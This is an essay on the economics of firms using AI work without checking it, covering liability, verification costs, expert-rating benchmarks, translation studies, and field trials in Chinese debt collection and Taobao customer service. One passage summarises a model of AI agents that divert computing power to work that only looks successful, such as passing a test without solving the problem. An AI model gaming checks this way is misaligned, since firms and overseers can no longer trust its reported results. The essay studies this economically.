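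If the marginal customers care more about service than the average customer does, the company may instead provide too much quality. The example also assumes that everyone gets the same service. If the company sold AI support for $40 and human support for $50, it would earn $34,800, more than from either alone. Selling both suits customer service better than a printed manual, where every reader gets the same text. But a monopolist may make the basic version worse to sell more of the premium one, as Mussa and Rosen pointed out.

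### Harm that the firm does not pay for

Some people harmed by a firm's error never bought anything from the firm. A fork that comes loose might injure a pedestrian, whose preferences don't affect the price of forks. The law can make the firm pay for this harm, but the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in the 1980s that it may fail to do so because the victim never brings a successful claim or the firm doesn't have enough money.

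In the manual example, if one claim in ten succeeds, an error costs the firm $1,000 on average, including its own $500. Raw output is still cheaper for the firm than post-editing, at $61 compared with $80. If one claim in four succeeds, raw output costs $106 and post-editing costs $95, so the firm switches to post-editing. The success rate can be far lower than either. In the medical estimate that Zellinger and Thomson used, only about one diagnostic error in 1,500 led to a lawsuit.

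Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Suppose post-editing costs $59 and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 million accident. Post-editing is then worth $200 to society, but only $10 to a firm with just $100,000 to lose, even if every victim sues and wins.

Insurance is the usual remedy proposed, because an insurer that charges more for unchecked translations makes the firm pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay, so the government has to make insurance compulsory. The article cites strong evidence from environmental law that the judgment-proof effect is real, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The insurer still has to find out which firms check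 their work, because charging them all the same premium gives them no extra reason to check.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) argues that competition generally makes firms more careful about errors they pay for. In its model, several firms build their services on one provider's language model. Accidents cost these firms money, and they can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Sales taken from rivals don't add to the industry's joint profit, so competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise that profit.

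By Tsoy's main measure, firms may invest more than is best for firms and consumers together. This requires at least three firms if their products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), and at least eight if they are looser substitutes (0.5).

However, that measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In the manual example, competition would make the firm give more weight to its own $500 loss, but not to the readers' $5,000 loss. Tsoy also finds that the model provider may invest too little in safety, because it can't charge for the full benefit of a safer model. Stronger competition can sometimes reduce total investment in safety by lowering profits.

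### If checking stays expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argue that unchecked AI work will become more common as AI improves. They compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the output. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the output is right, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer discovers some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Verification gets cheaper slowly, if at all, because it relies on human time and experience.

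A firm has a reason to automate a task if AI costs less than a person. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on safety. Each task therefore falls into one of four zones:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI costs more than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

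As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and those too expensive to check end up in the runaway risk zone. A firm can still make money there by using AI without checking, as long as the saving is larger than its own share of the expected losses, because other people bear the rest.

In the fork manual example, post-editing costs an extra $59 per document and saves the firm $20 in expected losses, or $220 if readers' losses are included. The manual is therefore in the runaway risk zone if the firm considers only its own losses, but in the safe zone if it has to pay for readers' losses too. The zone depends on the law as well as the technology, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. They also argue that firms check too little because other firms benefit for free from the tools and knowledge each firm develops.

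They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because experts gain experience by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In the simple version of the model, if wages stay the same, halving the time people spend on hands-on work and practice eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of checking. The experts' corrections also become training data that makes the next system cheaper to use.

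But checking may not stay expensive for every task. The model includes the whole wait until an outcome is known in the cost of checking, on the grounds that the expert is responsible for the result until then. A bilingual mechanic can spot a wrong tightening torque in seconds, without waiting for a fork to come loose. A simple program could compare every number in the Spanish manual with the English one. Catalini and colleagues themselves give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples of AI work that is easy to verify.

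A firm could also use a second AI model to check the first. Suppose the second model costs $1 per document and corrects half of the serious errors in the raw output. The firm's expected cost drops from $31 to $17, so it would buy the check voluntarily. The total cost, including readers' losses, drops from $331 to $167, slightly less than with post-editing. But if the second model tends to miss the kinds of errors the first one makes, and catches only one in ten, the total is still $299.

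Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be a serious problem, but they assume a large effect instead of measuring one. The evidence from translation so far mostly supports their expectation. The automatic checks that Seibold and colleagues and Zouhar and colleagues tried were unreliable.

A firm with many similar documents can also check a sample. Reviewing 300 of 10,000 manuals at $60 each adds $1.80 to the average cost of a manual. The sample gives the firm, its customers or an insurer a fairly good estimate of the error rate, but leaves the errors in the other 9,700 manuals.

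Checking will probably become cheap for errors that a quick test can catch, such as a wrong number, and stay expensive for errors that someone has to understand the text to catch, such as a mistranslated medical term. The price of human checking could fall for a while if translators who have lost other work compete for it, then rise if few people train to replace them.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to work that only looks successful, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Firms can pay for verification that discourages this. But if they all verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. More verification alone therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off, though a small coordinated shift of spending from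 AI capacity to verification can.

### When the worker's bar is too low for the firm

A firm can be on the losing side of the same problem. Take the numerical example from Huang and colleagues, in which the AI fails somewhat more often than the worker, and suppose doing a task by hand takes 2 units of effort. The value of each method, after subtracting the cost of effort, is:

| | Value to the worker | Value to the firm |
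|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI, unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, with a good checker | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is bad at finding errors does best by passing on the AI's output unchecked. This lowers the firm's value from 6.9 to 4.9, below the example's minimum of 6.4 for an acceptable worker. The good checker in the last row finds about 59% of the AI's errors, and both the worker and the firm gain. The same AI system can therefore make one employee much more useful and another unacceptable, even if they were equally good before.

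Improving the AI can leave the firm worse off. Suppose a worker can't check the AI's output at all, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does better by hand, and the firm gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker switches to using it unchecked, and the firm gets only 6.2. The AI would have to succeed about 74% of the time for the firm to get 7.2 again.

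Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how a firm might estimate these quantities. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case, but matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 without AI. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the example illustrates the model but is little evidence that it is right.

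Unlike readers, a firm sets the worker's pay and can inspect the work. In the model, more workers verify AI output when the firm rewards checks it can observe. But the firm may see only that someone opened the document and clicked "approve". If post-editors approve everything unread, the manual costs $60 to produce and still has the same error rate as raw output. The total cost is then $390, more than if the firm had openly used raw output.

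### Harm from layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a harm that would remain even if AI made no mistakes. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the industry. Suppose one of ten equal firms saves $20,000 by replacing a worker whose lost spending costs the industry $30,000. The firm loses only $3,000 of those sales, so it automates, but if all ten do the same, each ends up poorer. A monopolist would lose the whole $30,000 in sales, so it would keep the worker. In one illustrative case with many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

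The model holds quality fixed by design, so the problem is lost demand rather than a low quality bar. The effect is small if displaced workers quickly find other jobs or spend little on the industry's products. Most translators, for example, buy few translations, so the effect is more plausible across a whole economy than within one trade.

### When a higher bar leaves people with nothing

A legal minimum could help if firms set their bars too low, but it could also be too high. Requiring an expert for the Spanish manual would raise its total cost from $170 to $205. Even a rule requiring post-editing would leave the Slovene manual untranslated, because the company values it at only $40.

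Whether the rule would make Slovene riders worse off depends on what they would do without the raw translation. With it, their expected loss is $300. If they would struggle through the English manual instead and make serious mistakes 10% of the time, the rule raises that loss to $500. If they would ask a bike shop and make serious mistakes only 3% of the time, the rule lowers it to $150. A label saying nobody has checked the translation would cost almost nothing. Riders with a good bike shop nearby could then go there, and the others could still use the translation.

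## Ratings and blind comparisons of AI and professional work

The invented example assumed that serious errors remain in 6% of raw AI documents, 2% of post-edited ones and 1% of an expert's. Firms rarely know their real error rates. More often, the evidence comes from studies in which experienced people judge whether AI work is good enough, and the results depend a lot on the standard the researchers set.

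### Usable without edits

Mertens and colleagues used the lowest standard of the studies in this section. They turned 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation, into 12,078 short assignments. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then gave 60,845 scores to answers from 41 language models. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers.

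| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Usable as it is, better than an average worker's | 27% |
| 8 | Usable as it is, about as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 7 | Usable as it is, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 1–6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40% |

Of the answers, 60% were usable without edits and 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's. About 10% were therefore good enough for a manager to use but worse than an average worker's. This group is fairly small because most of the answers that were worse than a worker's also needed editing.

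The raters were guessing what a "hypothetical manager" would think. A real manager might be stricter, because mistakes cost the firm money, or more lenient, because they have a lot else to read. The raters also had no human answer to compare with, so they relied on their memory of colleagues' work to decide what an "average worker" would produce. Even work that matches an average worker's may fall short of expert quality.

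The selection of tasks favours AI. GPT-4 screened all 18,786 tasks in the database and kept the 63% on which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote the assignments, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for a written answer. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of occupations, at 69%, but this rate covers only the written part of such jobs, not physical work such as fitting a suspension fork.

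But the models are old. They came out between June 2023 and August 2025, and many were small or weak even then. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best available models rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. If that pace has continued, the best models of late 2026 should succeed nearly 80% of the time. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks by 2030, but regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

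### Compared with an expert's version

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a stricter test in *GDPval*, comparing AI work with an expert's version of the same task. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's and the expert's files without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Grok's output occasionally included the model's name.

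Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Without ties, two equally good professionals would each win half the time, so the best models have probably reached expert quality on most of these tasks.

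AI work that loses to an expert's can still be usable. The older GPT-5 beat the expert 39% of the time, so it lost at most 61% of the time. Other experts then rated a sample of the losing work. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% unfit for use. In 23% of cases they preferred the AI's version, disagreeing with the original grader. They rated the rest, just under half, acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

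If the sample is typical, at least 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, more than twice the share that beat the expert. Up to 29% of all its work was acceptable but worse than an expert's, whereas Mertens and colleagues found that 10% was acceptable but worse than an average worker's. The share of work that is usable but inferior grows when the AI is compared with a better worker.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost-adjusted bar. An average task cost $361 when an expert did it and less than a dollar when GPT-5 did. At most 1.8% of GPT-5's work was catastrophic, so a firm that used all of it unchecked would still save money if each catastrophic failure cost less than about $20,000. This assumes that experts never make such mistakes and that the firm notices and discards the merely bad work for free. Neither assumption is realistic, but the estimate shows why a firm might be tempted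 to use GPT-5.

Checking uses up much of the saving. Reviewing a deliverable took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86. If an expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected cost is about $306, only 15% less than having the expert do the task without AI. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the same procedure costs more than using no AI. But if GPT-5.5's work passes review 84.9% of the time and costs no more to check, the expected cost falls to about $140, because the expert redoes fewer tasks.

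### Whether a client would accept the finished job

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance jobs. They collected 240 projects, mostly from professionals on Upwork, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, audio editing and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633; the median price was $200.

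Three evaluators, who know which version is the professional's, judge whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The scale has no clear place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but that a client would still accept, perhaps at a discount. It therefore comes closer to measuring whether the AI matches expert quality than whether a client would accept its work.

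In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By July 2026, the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

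At a success rate of 15.8%, it isn't worthwhile to try AI first on every project. A client who always starts with AI and hires a freelancer when it fails saves money only if each attempt, including the time spent checking it, costs less than 15.8% of the freelancer's price. That is about $100 for the average project and $32 for the median one. The Center for AI Safety set Fable 5's spending limit at $150 per project. A client who knows which jobs AI does well can save much more by using it only for those.

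Newer models probably score higher. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, Fable 5.1 had scored 68.6% and Sonnet 5.5 75.5% by September 2026. But Mercor's tasks are different, so a high score on them doesn't measure how many freelance projects these models could finish.

### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Depending on which result they read, someone could conclude that AI is ready to replace most professionals or almost none.

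Much of the gap comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation or several files that have to match. The effect of the standard for success is clearer when the tasks are the same. In Mertens and colleagues' study, AI's success rate drops from 60% to 27% when the standard rises from "usable" to "better than an average worker's". GPT-5's success rate on GDPval drops from at least 82% to 39% when the standard rises from "usable" to "better than an expert's".

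Results also depend on the judge. Experts grading the same GDPval comparisons agreed only 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little. An AI judge is cheaper but can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched people's overall verdict on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

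In one project, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI judges are bad at that. So *GDPval* scores from an AI judge, such as those in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), shouldn't be read as expert ratings.

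### Longer tasks are not much harder

Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes a person and how often AI succeeds at it. If AI succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, it succeeds on about 53% of tasks that take a person ten times as long. An earlier study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks. At that rate, the same tenfold increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

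Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the tasks differ. In their model, success falls quickly when longer tasks have more steps that all have to be right, as in a program where one bug stops everything. A long office task may involve more reading and writing without depending on a longer chain of steps. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length could also flatten the relationship between length and success, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five and a half to explain the whole difference.

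The relationship between task length and AI performance differed between the other two tests. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and got steadily worse as tasks became longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with length. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person, but AI still can't do it. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

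Task length is therefore a poor guide to which jobs a firm can safely hand to AI. Models weren't reliable on short tasks either. Mertens and colleagues estimate that even the best models of 2025 reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

### Translation

In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) compared five ways of translating commercial text from English into ten languages. They work for Welocalize, a translation company that sells one of the methods, which they call AI post-editing. In it, a language model corrects an existing translation using a style guide and examples of approved translations. Software scored 71,262 segments averaging about eight words each. Sixty professional translators then judged a sample of 6,618 without knowing which system had produced each version.

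Counting ties, the translators ranked AI-corrected Google Translate output first in 57% of their rankings, uncorrected Google Translate in 44%, a language model translating directly in 41%, and DeepL in 38%. Google Translate and DeepL had no access to the style guides or approved examples, so both tools might do better for a client who supplied these.

The software gave its highest score, by a small margin, to a version of AI post-editing that reuses old translations where it can. This is probably because 36% of that version's segments came word for word from approved translations, which makes them likely to match the human translation the software used as its standard. The professional translators ranked this version second and found more major and critical errors in it, so a firm that relied on the software's scores would have bought the worse system.

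The rankings didn't include a human translation, so they can't show whether any of the five systems matches a professional. The error counts are more useful. The best system averaged 0.06 major or critical errors per segment in marketing text, 0.08 in text about products and 0.22 in text about medical devices. Three translators marked each segment, and Nunziatini and Speroni don't explain whether they counted an error again if more than one translator marked it. Even if they counted every error three times, a fork manual of 300 segments would contain about eight major or critical errors at the rate for product text.

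Translators can call a mistake major without knowing what a reader will do with the text, so some of those errors would harm nobody. Translators also find mistakes in human work. In the WMT records, commissioned human translations no longer reliably beat AI on the texts used at research conferences.

The best AI translation in late 2026 is probably as good as much of the human translation that firms buy for ordinary product and marketing text. It is probably still worse than expert translation of medical text and of passages where the right word depends on understanding the situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than human translators on Zouhar and colleagues' hard examples, although newer models may have narrowed that gap.

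The large savings come from not paying a person, so choosing a weaker system to save more money makes little sense at these prices. Google Translate costs about $1.00 for 600 segments, and direct translation by the language model costs about $0.40. A firm that dropped Google's draft and had the language model translate product text directly would save roughly a dollar, but would get 0.13 major or critical errors per segment instead of 0.08, or 30 more errors over 600 segments.

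### Editing

Welocalize's system also provides some evidence about editing. The language model gets a draft and a style guide and has to decide what to change, as a copy-editor does. In the version that reuses old translations, some drafts are "fuzzy matches", translations of similar but not identical sentences. For example, the old fork manual might say to tighten four bolts, while the new one says to tighten two. The old translation reads well, so an editor who checks only the language will leave the wrong number in.

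Fuzzy matches made up 19% of segments but contained 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the AI editor may preserve or amplify mistakes when its draft is unreliable. But the version with fuzzy matches would have had slightly more severe errors than the one based on Google Translate even without those segments, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the severe errors may come from old translations that the system reuses without editing.

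AI is also poor at judging its own drafts unless someone makes it check them. The Center for AI Safety found that models tend to overrate their own work, and that results improved when a separate AI reviewer acted as a demanding client and sent the work back. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to inspect its files before delivering them. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of comparisons it won rose by 5 percentage points.

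Mertens and colleagues' figures are too broad to settle how AI compares with a copy-editor. In the group of occupations that includes editors, translators and illustrators, 57.4% of answers were usable without edits. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers under 700 words, so the raters couldn't tell whether a model would notice contradictions between distant pages of a book.

The best systems are probably close to expert quality at correcting grammar and applying a style guide in short texts. There is much less reason to trust them with the consistency checks and queries that a whole book needs. The fuzzy matches suggest that an AI editor is likely to leave fluent but wrong sentences uncorrected.

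### Illustration

In 2025, AI equalled or beat professional freelancers on several image projects, such as advertisements and logos, in a test by Mazeika and colleagues. Other AI drawings in the test looked like a child's, built out of basic shapes, and a house changed appearance between views.

By July 2026, AI's harder visual work had improved but was still below professional quality. One client wanted a 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on inspection the evaluators found that the prongs holding the stone were crude. Its animated advertisement for a tree-care company moved more smoothly and followed the voiceover better than older models' versions, and its floor plan was more accurate. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client wouldn't accept any of the three as finished work.

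AI can therefore reach expert quality on a single picture that only has to look good, such as one for the fork maker's website. It is still worse than experts on many jobs where the drawing must be accurate, match other drawings or come with files that someone else can use. An exploded drawing that shows the order of the washers is one of these harder jobs. The bathroom project suggests that a client may not see the difference. A homeowner might be happy with GPT-5.5's picture, but a builder would need the 3D model to be right.

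These evaluators judged whether the work met a brief, not whether it would sell. An advertisement that a designer considers clumsy may bring in as many customers as a polished one, so a firm that cares mainly about sales could reasonably accept pictures that fail the Remote Labor Index.

### Customer service

None of these tests includes a real conversation with a customer. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public scoreboard for one of them, lists customer service as excluded because that work requires direct contact with clients. GDPval gives the model all its instructions at the start, and Mertens and colleagues had each model answer a single prompt.

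In office and administrative support, which includes customer service, 63.9% of answers were usable without edits, so models can probably draft an adequate reply to most written enquiries. But a good agent also has to find out what the customer wants and get the problem fixed, and only tests with live customers can measure that. The ratings therefore don't show whether AI is equal to an expert agent or worse.

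### What a single rating can miss

If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 documents, a sample of one document for each of the 220 GDPval tasks that experts graded has a 64% chance of containing no such mistake. At the same rate, a firm that publishes 10,000 of the model's documents a year would publish about 20 that contain one. Rating one answer per task also can't show whether the model would succeed if someone gave it the same task again.

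Raters can also miss mistakes. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, for projects that took a professional 29 hours. That is probably long enough to reject a video that stops after 8 seconds, but it may not be long enough to find a wrong measurement in a floor plan. Some of the work that passed could therefore contain errors that the client would discover later.

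Clients also leave things out of their briefs. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote their tasks with prompts 42% as long, omitting details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job. A firm can close part of this gap by writing better instructions, but the adoption formula should include the time spent writing them.

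Finally, a rating doesn't capture what happens after the work is used. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. A translator who rates the Spanish fork manual can see that a sentence is clear and matches the English. But if the English gives the wrong torque, or a clear sentence still leads riders to tighten the wrong bolt, the company will learn about it from returned forks and injury claims.

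## Field experiments in customer service and debt collection

Unlike ratings, field experiments can show what customers do after AI serves them, such as whether they pay, come back with the same problem or leave.

A firm can't tell whether its AI does worse than its staff just by comparing their results, because the AI usually gets the easier cases. Suppose the fork maker's chatbot resolves 90% of questions about delivery dates, while its staff resolve 70% of complaints about leaking forks. The chatbot looks better even if the staff would have resolved 95% of the delivery questions. If the company assigned cases at random, the chatbot and the staff would get about the same mix, and a large difference in results would have to come from who handled the cases.

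A randomised trial at a working firm also captures changes in behaviour. Customers may act differently when they realise they are talking to a machine, and staff may work differently when AI takes over some of their cases. But most trials cover only a few weeks or months at one firm, so they can miss harm that appears later.

### Debt collection in China

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online lender in China that uses both people and AI to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. The debts in the study entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022. The AI callers followed a script, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A caller built on a current language model would be much more flexible.

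Under the lender's rules for borrowers who had fallen behind before, AI callers permanently handled nearly all debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left to repay. Slightly larger debts could also start with AI, but people took over by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayments at the cutoff is probably due to the callers.

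For larger debts, the lender ran a true experiment. Every month it took a random 10% of the borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time and split them in half. People called one half from the start. AI called the other half through the fifth day, and people took over on the sixth.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount the lender had collected, discounting money that arrived later. The table shows how far AI fell short of human callers, in percentage points of the overdue amount.

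| Days after the due date | AI throughout (small debts) | AI until day 5, then people (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | about 5 | 0.7 |

On small debts, AI had collected 9 yuan less than human collectors per 100 yuan overdue after a month. The gap then narrowed, perhaps partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day for a year while the human collectors called less and less. Among borrowers with good credit scores, the gap shrank to around 2 yuan. Choi and colleagues suggest that these borrowers mainly need a reminder, which AI can provide, while riskier borrowers need persuading.

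On larger debts, the gap grew to 12 points by day 5, when AI had collected about a quarter less than people. After people took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months.

The borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those whom only people had called, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for those whom AI had called first, and they were still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth payment.

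Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the company. But the lender usually assigned borrowers who fell behind again to the same kind of caller as before, so many of them had more than four days of AI calls. Some may have learned that paying late leads only to a few automated calls, which are easy to ignore. The lender loses money either way, but a friendlier AI would help only if the problem is alienation.

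### Why people collected more

Borrowers weren't much more likely to hang up on AI than on a person in the first ten seconds. But in the first call each borrower answered, AI was 21 percentage points less likely than a person to get a promise to pay. Borrowers who had promised a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had promised an AI. People may feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, but the borrowers who make promises to AI may also differ from those who make them to people.

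Human callers also phoned more often than the AI, but this seems to explain little of the difference. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer wait between AI calls accounts for 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap between AI and human callers on the first day of calling.

The researchers tested whether any weak start does lasting damage by looking at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human caller. These borrowers paid 1 to 1.5 points less on the first day, but the difference mostly disappeared within days. This suggests that AI calls do some special harm. However, the AI's initial shortfall was several times larger, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same lasting damage.

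Human callers outperformed AI partly by phoning people other than the borrower. Until April 2022, they were much more likely than AI to call a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues. After that date, the lender stopped all such calls before the fifth day, and AI's shortfall through day 4 was 9.4 points instead of 13.3. The lender would count the extra money as better work, even if the calls bothered the people who received them.

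### Whether the AI callers paid for themselves

AI callers cost almost nothing per call, so the lender could accept somewhat lower repayments. When Choi and colleagues subtracted the human callers' pay, the difference between AI and human callers on small debts was no longer statistically significant after about eight months.

On larger debts, using AI for the first few days still left the lender worse off after a year, by 0.39% of the amount overdue. That figure weights each yuan equally; if each debt is weighted equally instead, the difference eventually becomes statistically insignificant. The average late payment across all the lender's overdue debts was 1,128 yuan, so the loss on a payment of that size would be about 4 yuan, or 60 cents.

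This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, which could easily exceed 60 cents per debt. It also leaves out the cost of the AI software and the later missed payments. AI that collected a quarter less than people in the first five days may therefore have come close to matching them once costs are counted, but only because people took over on the sixth day.

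### An AI agent on Taobao

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested a newer system on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The system used a language model to talk to customers and carry out service tasks itself. Between 15 and 31 August 2024, Alibaba gave it to 302 of 647 customer service workers, chosen at random. The workers handled 680,676 chats over the whole study.

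The AI took only standard questions, which made up less than 10% of chats. The worker supervised these chats while handling the other customers. Software also monitored the AI's chats and handed the worker any that seemed likely to fail.

On the standard questions, chats were about 15% shorter with AI, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days didn't clearly change.

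Wang and colleagues then grouped the AI's chats by outcome and compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from the start. The shares in the table come from the sizes of these matched groups.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
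| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 9% | 50% longer | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |

Escalation worked for technical problems, where the customer needed something the AI couldn't do. The chat lasted longer when the worker took over, but the customer was about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat.

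Human intervention worked badly for unhappy customers, partly because it came too late. The software flagged these chats only after a customer had expressed frustration, whereas it could flag a technical problem while the customer was still calm. Workers accounted for 65% of the exchanges in chats with technical problems but only 43% in chats with unhappy customers, which suggests that workers joined those chats later.

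Workers also made less effort with unhappy customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 for technical problems, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. The pay scheme may also have discouraged effort. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, but Alibaba paid them by volume for AI-eligible chats. The same scheme covered technical problems, so it can't explain why those takeovers went better.

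The figure of −0.93 probably overstates the harm AI did to this group. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, but they couldn't know which customers in the comparison group would have become angry with an AI. Some of the unhappy customers would probably have given a person a low rating too. The overall drop of 0.41 points doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the random assignment of workers.

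Better escalation would also leave most of the fall in ratings in place, because the chats that AI finished alone account for more than 60% of it, going by the number of rated chats in each group. These customers came back about as often as those who had talked to a person, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as often, but they liked the service much less. Alibaba might reasonably treat this as a minor problem unless these customers later buy less.

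### The benefit to other customers

The supervising workers gave better service in the chats that didn't involve AI. They switched away from these customers less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to someone else. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points, and the chats were about 2% shorter.

This small gain applied to more than nine-tenths of all chats, so it offset the large loss for customers with standard questions, whose chats the AI handled. The average rating across all chats was 0.055 points higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

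If the gain and the loss per chat both stayed the same, the average rating would start to fall once AI handled more than about 18% of chats. The gain might grow as workers get more time for the remaining customers, but AI would also have to take on less standard questions.

The labour savings were probably modest as well. The AI finished about a third of its chats without help, or at most 3.5% of all chats, and workers still had to supervise those chats. Alibaba nevertheless gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

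### AI that advises the agent

Customers seem to get better service when AI only suggests what a human agent could write. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an earlier trial at Alibaba with 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. In January and February 2024, a random half could see AI suggestions about what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, which they could send, edit or ignore.

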